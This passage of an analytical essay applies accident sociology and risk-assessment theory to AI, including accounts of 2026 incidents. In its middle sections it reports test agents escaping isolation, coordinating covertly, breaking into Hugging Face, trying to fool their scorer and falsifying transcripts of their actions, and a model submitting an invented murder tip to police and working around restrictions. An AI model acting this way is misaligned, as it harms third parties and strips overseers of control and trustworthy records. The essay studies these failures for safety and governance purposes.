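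In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had repeatedly gone through the same five steps. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially recorded that the risk had risen, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into a seal, which the design did not allow for. They then tested seals with deeper cuts, found that these still held, and concluded that they had a safety margin. Some erosion became normal, and when worse damage appeared, they compared it with the new normal instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

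On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, which looked weak because gas had got past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees Fahrenheit as well as on the coldest earlier flight, at 53. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Vaughan concluded that people had followed the rules for such decisions, so she did not blame misconduct.

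Perrow disagreed with Vaughan and thought that managers had simply used their power over engineers who knew better. If he was right, protecting dissenters might have saved the crew. Vaughan's account implies that new managers would probably have learned to see the seals as the old ones had.

### Rules that staff make up

In *Unruly Technology* (1988), Brian Wynne argued that working technologies depend on informal rules, which staff develop as they learn how a particular machine behaves. These rules often differ from the official ones. The public, in his account, imagines that experts run a technology by clear rules and that accidents happen when somebody breaks them.

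An explosion at a waterworks at Abbeystead, in Lancashire, fits his description. The designers had expected a long tunnel to stay full of water. Staff had taken to leaving a valve partly open, so some of the tunnel emptied while the pumps were off, and methane collected in the space. In May 1984 somebody started the pumps during a visit by local residents. The water pushed the gas into the room where the visitors were standing, and it exploded, killing sixteen people.

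Wynne's argument is a good reason not to treat a company's written procedures as a description of what its staff do. It should also make investigators cautious about blaming accidents on broken rules. If every working organisation departs from its rules, investigators will find broken rules after any accident, whether or not these caused it.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying several of these organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers, whose young crews land jets at night on a short, moving deck.

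The carriers seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when planes were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one often-repeated story, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the officers commended the sailor at a ceremony.

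The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the evidence to favour the Berkeley researchers, but he found a series of near-accidents, some of which the military had been reluctant to learn from, and sided mostly with Perrow. An aircraft carrier is also only partly comparable to an AI company. Its crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with machines that change slowly, whereas an AI company tests a new model because it does not yet know what the model can do.

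### Lessons that AI developers have not learned

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. Its title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, and AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. The paper argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines, but that developers treat it as a property of the model that a benchmark can measure.

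Kroll and colleagues list six mistakes that organisations keep making: they underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, rush constantly, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and shift blame onto operators and users. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank, for example, ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. At Chernobyl, managers put off a planned safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, which left the night shift with a hazard it did not recognise. Kroll and colleagues see the same failings in AI companies where safety reviewers cannot veto a release and research on harms has to pass through the legal and publicity departments.

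They do not think a company can install a safety culture the way it installs software. An official dissenter achieves little if colleagues treat the objections as a formality, and producing documents can become a ritual. They prefer an arrangement that large internet companies already use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Managers can still overrule this, but doing so has some negative consequences and requires an explanation afterwards.

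This is sensible advice, but its evidence comes from disasters. Many rushed and secretive organisations never have a disaster, and the paper gives no way of counting them. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem, because they chose organisations with good records.

Kroll and colleagues are least convincing on what is new about AI. They reject questions about risk "from AI" and write that unexpected behaviour is "just a specific kind of surprise, not evidence of inherently new capabilities". That may be true of most software, but an AI system, unlike an O-ring, could search for a way past the people guarding it.

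### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

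| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in a shared software store | Had given the agents a shared login for the store |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | A team noticed at about this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the notes |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the store | Traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
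| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the routes they had found and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt their message board and broke into Hugging Face | Had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning in these tests |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |

The left-hand column explains things that the right-hand column cannot. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company, and many agents recognised that it lay outside their task before they joined in. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. They were afraid of a check that OpenAI had never switched on, so the attack would not have improved their scores. Agents with the same access also behaved differently from one another. Some read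 the message board and refused to take part, and one of these reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another agent paused over an unauthorised step but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's decisions explain why the agents had the opportunity, why the episode lasted so long, and some of the agents' conduct. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In training, the company had also unintentionally rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. After the incident, OpenAI compared settings and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. It also calculated that its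 current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Perrow's complex interaction is easy to recognise, because a store for software packages became a message board and then a route to the internet. Tight coupling is harder to find. The agents worked fast, but staff had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack and could have stopped the tests at any time. The decision of 27 June looks more like one of Vaughan's steps, in which people examine a warning, explain it and carry on. But NASA's engineers debated the seals openly for years, while at OpenAI the knowledge stayed with whoever had seen the alert. Wynne would have expected the gap between the agents' official isolation and the shared login that made the work easier.

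Investigators have mostly examined either the technology or the organisation behind it. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope. METR is open about these limits, but someone who read only its account could easily fall into the sociotechnical blindness that Johnson and Verdicchio described.

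California argued the opposite when it sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

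"Entirely" is too strong, because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws, and almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. But OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to a quicker response. California and OpenAI also disagree about how the company found out. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and it contacted Hugging Face the next day, although Hugging Face had announced a security incident on 16 July.

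KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the company's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. If so, OpenAI's own culture cannot fully explain the problem. The reply does not rule out organisational failure, however, because the laboratories train their models in similar ways and compete with one another. Comparing companies that train their models alike but monitor them differently would show how much monitoring matters.

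### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

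The company disclosed the case on 9 October with several others, some involving federal agencies. It described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude, unable to complete a task, works around a restriction instead of stopping. In two cases, for instance, models obtained public data without paying the usual fee. The agents' conduct explains those cases fairly well.

Organisational failure explains less about the fake murder tip. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nobody had explicitly told it not to submit forms. Filling in the form is the obvious thing to do on a page asking for tips, so the decision to let a model practise on random live websites made something like this likely. But that decision does not explain the false witness.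 The model could have summarised the page instead, or stopped when it saw what the form was for.

Only the organisation can explain the delay in telling the police about the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Almost all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. That points to poor monitoring more than to concealment, though nine days is a long time to leave a false statement about a murder uncorrected.

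Anthropic had already struggled to search its own records. In July it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which its models had got into other people's systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only after it began gathering material in August at the request of METR, an outside organisation.

Responsibility is also unclear in law. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" who knows they have no information to pretend to give it to the police. A model is not a person, and no employee knew about the tip when the model sent it, so an investigator looking only for a liar would find nobody.

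### Conduct that nobody ordered

The break-in at Hugging Face probably required both the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's poor handling of the test. Agents that kept to their task would have left Hugging Face alone, however carelessly OpenAI had arranged the test. Better monitoring would probably have let staff end the test in time, even with the same agents. OpenAI's description, "dangerous actions that no human directed", is accurate, but it also helps the company's defence, much as talk of a reckless culture helps the case against it. Winner had described how large systems let everyone blame someone else, and now people can also blame the software.

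Both companies have acted on both explanations. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible, and it now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Like the carrier's rule about landings, this pause rule settles in advance what a junior employee may do. Anthropic is also changing its training, and it has switched off internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring works. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has also built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human.

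All these organisational remedies depend on reliable records, so the sociology of accidents also needs to consider technology that can falsify them. Vaughan could reconstruct the Challenger decision from NASA's files because the O-rings could not affect what was in them. At OpenAI, agents worked on ways to edit or falsify the transcripts of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All of it was small in scale, and Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer. But a safety team still needs accurate logs to learn from near misses.

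METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. They would have to examine the company's decisions along with the transcripts, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

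## Adding social responses to risk scenarios

Writers of scenarios about the next few decades have to guess what companies, voters and governments will do, and the easiest guess is that they will carry on as before. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this assumption in two well-known scenarios, neither of which involves a sudden takeover by machines.

### Two slow catastrophes

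Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think economies and governments serve people as well as they do more because they have never been able to function without them than because people vote and choose what to buy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so movements that destroyed their own followers tended to die out.

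In their scenario, AI gradually becomes the cheaper way to do almost any job, and firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't. As workers lose income, they can buy less, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. In the milder version, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Both versions could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

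Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual takeover story "decisive". She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Her example is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everybody, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. People don't trust each other enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

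Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but most of the economies it hit were growing again within a year or two, so it is weak evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

### Feedback in one direction

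Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios include only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same. In them, job losses weaken citizens, who then get worse governments, which protect fewer jobs. Neither scenario includes negative feedback, in which a change causes less of the same, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. He considers the scenarios technologically deterministic for this reason, although both include economics and politics.

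Both scenarios include some forces that could limit the harm. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she writes in a footnote that negative feedback might contain a crisis up to some threshold. Citizens in her scenario resist surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues spend a section on whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. But neither paper gives much detail about who would resist, what resources they would have or whether they might win. In Kasirzadeh's story, for example, two-fifths of jobs disappear, and a reader may wonder how voters responded.

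### Beliefs and movements

Jedlička fills this gap with a series of social mechanisms, by which he means causal processes that recur in different times and places. He starts with interpretation, because people respond to what they think is happening. His example is the sociologist Robert Merton's bank run, in which customers wrongly think that a sound bank is about to fail and make it fail by all withdrawing their savings at once. Their belief is self-fulfilling, like the one MacKenzie found behind missile accuracy.

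Beliefs about AI could have similar effects. Jedlička points out that workers who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management will be just as angry at it as if it had caused them. He says that the two scenarios ignore interpretation, but Kulveit and colleagues do describe a self-fulfilling belief, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, and firms stop paying for the training. Skilled workers become scarce, and employers then need the AI. If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now rely on software whether or not it was good enough. Beliefs can also be self-defeating, as Brown and Duguid hoped Joy's would be, so an analyst has to ask how people who believe a prediction are likely to respond to it.

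People also organise to resist technology. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The government suppressed the Luddites with soldiers and hangings. The farm labourers had more success, since threshing machines did not return on the old scale for some time.

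He also expects countermobilisation. People whose wages depend on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists", with money and political connections, while people who have lost work or independence could become "anti-AI radicals". Each group would define itself against the other. Many of the workers now at risk are professionals, who may be better at organising than hand-loom weavers were. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

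### Railways, borders and robots

Another of Jedlička's mechanisms is lock-in, in which people have built so much on a choice that they can't easily reverse it. Bijker said much the same happens after closure. British railway companies fought over how far apart to lay their rails until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. It chose the narrower gauge, largely because far more of it had already been laid, although trains on the broader gauge had done better in speed trials. In the United States, where companies had used more than twenty gauges, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one of them become standard.

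Early decisions about AI could last in the same way. Developers are now choosing what data to train on, what their models refuse to do and whether to publish the weights, and those choices may carry over to later models. Lock-in can help or hurt. A rule that a doctor must approve every prescription might last for decades if legislators write it early, but so might a hospital's dependence on software that nobody there understands.

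Countries will probably also respond differently. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent". Jedlička replies that the European Union has strong protections for workers and a strict AI law, that the Communist Party can hold back deployment in China, and that the United States has left much more to companies. One region might therefore keep people in jobs that another has automated. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered this and were not reassured, because the countries that give up the most human control may also become the richest and strongest. This is Dafoe's argument about competition, so differences between countries protect people only where a cautious country can stay cautious despite the competition.

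The last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, come from psychology. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots designed to be warm and pleasant to touch. The robots could not speak, yet the children turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow fond of an AI companion may later object to restrictions on it. Others may feel reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away, and turn against systems that monitor or instruct them. Children's attachment to robots is weak evidence about political movements, and Jedlička offers this part only as a sketch. But it shows that social responses need not reduce risk, since attachment could make a dangerous system much harder to withdraw.

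### The social singularity

A technological singularity usually means a point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms society beyond recognition. Most writers assume that the social upheaval comes at the same time or afterwards. Jedlička thinks society could change abruptly beforehand, because people expect the technological singularity, and he calls this a "social singularity". The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and slow regulation do not count.

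The upheaval might stop AI development altogether. A government might instead crush the upheaval and leave the companies stronger than before, or people might fail to change anything in time to prevent the technological singularity. Jedlička does not try to predict when the upheaval would happen, since revolutions have often surprised even their participants.

Jedlička's idea of a social singularity is useful because scenario writers who place all social effects after the technology will miss the ones that change the technology. But the theory is loose, since he could attribute opposite outcomes to a social singularity, such as AI development stopping or a frightened government spending heavily on it. He also doesn't say how much redirection is enough, so we can't tell from his definition whether the nineteen-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models qualifies.

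### When nobody needs the people who object

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not simply notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that resistance has usually worked because powerful people needed something from those who resisted. The screenwriters could win because studios still needed their scripts. Governments listen to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, or let a government fall. Automated forces might do neither, and automated surveillance might let the police break up a protest before it starts.

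The obvious remedies may take away people's remaining influence. Suppose the government taxes the AI companies and pays everybody an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people solve an economic problem by trusting the state more just when they have less influence over it.

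This seriously weakens Jedlička's use of history. He treats weak resistance as a mere assumption, although the scenario included reasons for it, and the rebels he cites all lived in societies that could not have run without people like them. He needs a case in which people won concessions from a government that did not need them. Pensioners come close, since most have stopped working and politicians still court them, but they vote in countries that need everybody else's labour. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it had already been one for decades. Perhaps institutions that people build while they have bargaining power can last for a time after they lose it.

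But the answer covers only the later part of the scenario. For years, perhaps decades, firms would still need workers and governments would still need taxpayers, so people could strike and vote as effectively as ever. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene now, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

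### The laws of 2026

American politics in 2026 offers a first look at that early period. California's law on the most advanced AI took effect in January, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer could not easily avoid them.

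Members of Congress reacted quickly to the break-in at Hugging Face by introducing bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, on audits and incident reports, the same day. One supporter of that bill cited the week's events in a statement from Rep. Trahan's office, but the bill grew out of a draft published in early June.

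*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which is close to what the companies' own employees had asked for in July.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new campaign, based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all work on the most advanced models.

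Opponents of AI regulation mobilised just as fast. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed one. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the state laws may already be hard to undo. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden them, but none of the three December proposals would override a stronger state law.

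All this counts against the view that the public are onlookers, but whether the response will come soon enough is much less clear. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House, and one of the bills' authors called the process "frustratingly slow". None of the three December proposals is law.

Even a law that passes takes time to work. New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025, about eighteen months before it takes effect. Illinois's governor signed a law in July 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's audits do not start until January 2028, eighteen months later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect eighteen months after passing, though its emergency powers would start almost at once. By contrast,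 OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face about six weeks after their first unauthorised use of the internet.

The laws are also mild, and some of their wording misses the dangers that prompted it. In New York and Illinois, the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act was inspired by a break-in that began inside a test, but it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

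New York's law has a similar gap for slow catastrophes. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story would qualify, but the gradual scenario might never do so, because people may lose their influence without any single incident causing it.

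Jedlička's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to that of Kulveit and colleagues. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society suffers attacks and mass unemployment that everybody can see, and in 2026 a single break-in led to bills in Congress within days. In Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario, the economy may be booming, and people would have to organise against a loss that does not affect their finances until late. The exit poll suggests that they might do so anyway, over something as ordinary as a nearby data centre.

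### A chain with a warning in it

Jedlička admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. A small calculation with invented numbers shows one way to begin.

Risk analysts often describe a catastrophe as a chain of events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford to live. Suppose an analyst uses a simpler chain and assigns a probability of 0.8 to wide deployment of AI, 0.3 to serious loss of control after that, and 0.2 to failure to correct the problem. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.8 percent.

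The 0.2 chance that correction fails does not distinguish between the ways people might respond. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a visible warning, such as a serious accident, comes first. Governments may then restrict AI (0.5), change nothing (0.3), or decide they must race to get ahead of their rivals (0.2), much as Einstein's warning helped start the Manhattan Project. The chance that correction fails drops to 0.05 if they restrict AI and rises to 0.4 if they race.

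| What happens | Chance of this branch | Chance that correction fails | Risk of catastrophe on this branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.40 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Warning, then restriction | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Warning, then no change | 0.18 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Warning, then a race | 0.12 | 0.4 | 9.6% |

Weighting each branch by its chance gives a total risk of about 4.3 percent. Since the inputs are guesses, the difference from 4.8 percent is too small to matter. The individual branches are more informative, because the risk in the worst one is eight times the risk in the best. If the analyst swaps the chances of restriction and a race, the total rises to about 5.8 percent, which means the warning raises the risk on average.

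People who disagree about the total risk can now argue about how frightened governments behave, and there is some evidence on that. With these numbers, a race adds more risk than a restriction removes, so warnings reduce the total only if restriction is at least a third more likely than a race. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues would instead dispute the 0.05, arguing that restrictions will fail more often once governments and firms can manage without people.

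The analyst can also include the delays of 2026. With the original chances, in which governments are more likely to restrict AI than to race, the total returns to about 4.8 percent if half of the restrictions take effect too late to matter. This is about the same as the total with no response.

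## Using the critique in a risk assessment

Official risk assessments usually multiply the amount of a possible loss by the probability that it will occur, according to Bareis and colleagues. This formula works when people agree about what they stand to lose and can defend their estimate of the probability. Neither condition holds for an AI catastrophe, but STS scholars have suggested what an analyst can do instead.

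### Probability times loss

Suppose a company sells 100,000 kettles a year. One kettle in 20,000 gives its owner an electric shock, and each shock costs the company £8,000 on average. The company can expect five shocks a year, costing £40,000 in total, so it should be willing to pay £30,000 a year for a switch that prevents them. Nobody disputes that a shock is a harm, and the company has records of many kettles.

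The risk of human extinction is much harder to assess. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 10 percent chance that AI kills everybody gives an expected loss of 800 million lives. Bareis and colleagues mention a paper which suggests that language models could help reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. If the catastrophe killed everybody, the expected loss would then be 4 million lives, 200 times smaller. Nobody has records that could show which probability is closer to the truth.

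People also disagree about how to count the loss. Some philosophers include everyone who would otherwise have been born, which can make extinction so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any present harm. If only people alive today count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, the same as the certain death of 8,000 people. Many would consider those two prospects very different, and they could reject the formula's answer even if they accepted both the probability and the size of the loss.

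### Four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex who has sat on official advisory committees, thinks experts use the formula far too widely. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he distinguishes four conditions, depending on how confident people are about the probabilities and about the outcomes.

| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are unclear or disputed |
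|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk: calculate the expected loss | Ambiguity: compare how different people define and rank the harms |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: test how far the decision depends on the guesses | Ignorance: keep options open and watch for surprises |

Kettles and road accidents are cases of risk. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no firm basis for saying how likely it is. They can still assign a probability, but equally careful people will assign different ones. An analyst can then ask whether the difference affects the decision.

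Suppose an official has to decide whether a company may release a new model now or must wait a year for more tests. The costs below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 500 |
| Wait a year | 10 | 50 |

One method is to minimise regret, the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice. Releasing a dangerous model brings a regret of 450, while waiting with a safe one brings a regret of 10, so an official who wants to avoid the worst regret will wait. This method requires no probabilities. Another method is to find the probability at which the decision changes. With these losses, waiting has the lower expected loss if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2.2 percent. Two advisers who put that chance at 5 and 30 percent don't need to settle their disagreement,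 because both should tell the official to wait.

Ambiguity can remain even after the event, because people may agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it was harmful. With genetically modified crops, some people worried about health, others about wildlife, and others about who would own the seeds. Stirling has used a method called multicriteria mapping, in which people score each option on several criteria and decide how much each criterion should count. Suppose everybody scores publishing a model's weights at 3 out of 10 for safety and 8 for openness, and selling access to the model at 7 for safety and 4 for openness. Someone who counts safety for 60 percent and openness for 40 percent will prefer selling access, by 5.8 to 5.0. Someone who reverses those percentages will prefer publishing, by 6.0 to 5.2. More safety tests won't settle their disagreement unless the tests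 change the scores.

Under ignorance, people do not know all the possible outcomes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and harmless, so nobody had listed ozone loss as a possibility. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling recommends asking how easily people could reverse a choice if it proved to be a mistake, and pursuing several approaches at once. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so ignorance is a reason to release open-weight models in stages.

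Stirling's best evidence that experts overuse the formula comes from energy. He compared 63 studies of what various energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read just one study would not have known how uncertain its results were.

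The four conditions describe how people regard their knowledge, so people can disagree about which condition they are in. A company may treat the release of a model as a risk it can calculate, while its critics see it as a case of ignorance. An official can use that disagreement as a reason to ask the company for the records behind its probabilities.

### Purpose, people and interests

Stirling's table helps an analyst choose a method, but not decide what to ask. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) proposes four questions for almost any project that would change society: what the project is for, whom it might hurt, who would gain, and how anyone could find out.

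The question about purpose concerns framing. Regulators who test chemicals one at a time will not learn what they do in combination, however good the tests are. Similarly, an AI company that tests one agent at a time could miss what 1,200 agents do when they find a way to communicate.

Jasanoff's question about who will be hurt is about vulnerability. Analysts often sort people into groups by age or sex and treat them as passive. This leaves out local history, whether neighbours help one another, and other factors that may affect who recovers from a disaster. Jasanoff also asks who benefits, and she found that governments had few ways to study how gains and losses are distributed. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment might have studied this, but it closed in 1995.

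The last question is about learning, which is hard because people can draw different lessons from the same failure. A gas leak at a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The chemical industry learned only the lessons that fitted its existing methods. It improved its accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a dangerous technology to a country with very different industrial practices.

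Jasanoff's questions would suit a dam as well as an AI model. Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist specifically for claims about AI catastrophe, which they drew from their review of 81 papers. It covers five subjects:

- How does the author define AI? Do they rely on games and benchmarks, or describe machines as if they were people?
- What would show that people had lost control? Does the argument depend on consciousness, or switch without explanation from today's AI to a much more powerful kind?
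- Does the author expect capabilities to grow steadily, explosively, or only if certain things happen?
- Which material and political conditions does the author assume, such as ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Who is speaking, and do they have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

These are good questions, but the list is one-sided because its purpose is to find faults in warnings. It includes a question about who benefits from drawing attention to AI but none about who benefits from playing down its dangers. An analyst should put the same questions to people who offer reassurance.

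### A procedure

An analyst could combine all this into six steps:

1. Restate the claim so that people could later tell whether it came true, with an outcome, a date and the kind of AI involved.
2. Write down the events that would have to happen first, and what each requires from machines, materials and people.
3. For each event, decide which of Stirling's four conditions applies, and choose a method to match.
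4. Ask who would be hurt, who would benefit, and who knows something relevant but has not been asked.
5. Note what the speaker stands to gain and is in a position to know, and use this only to decide what to check.
6. List the evidence that would raise or lower the estimate, and set a date to look again.

The order matters most at the start. An analyst who begins with the speaker's interests may never get as far as the claim.

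### Hubinger's 10 percent

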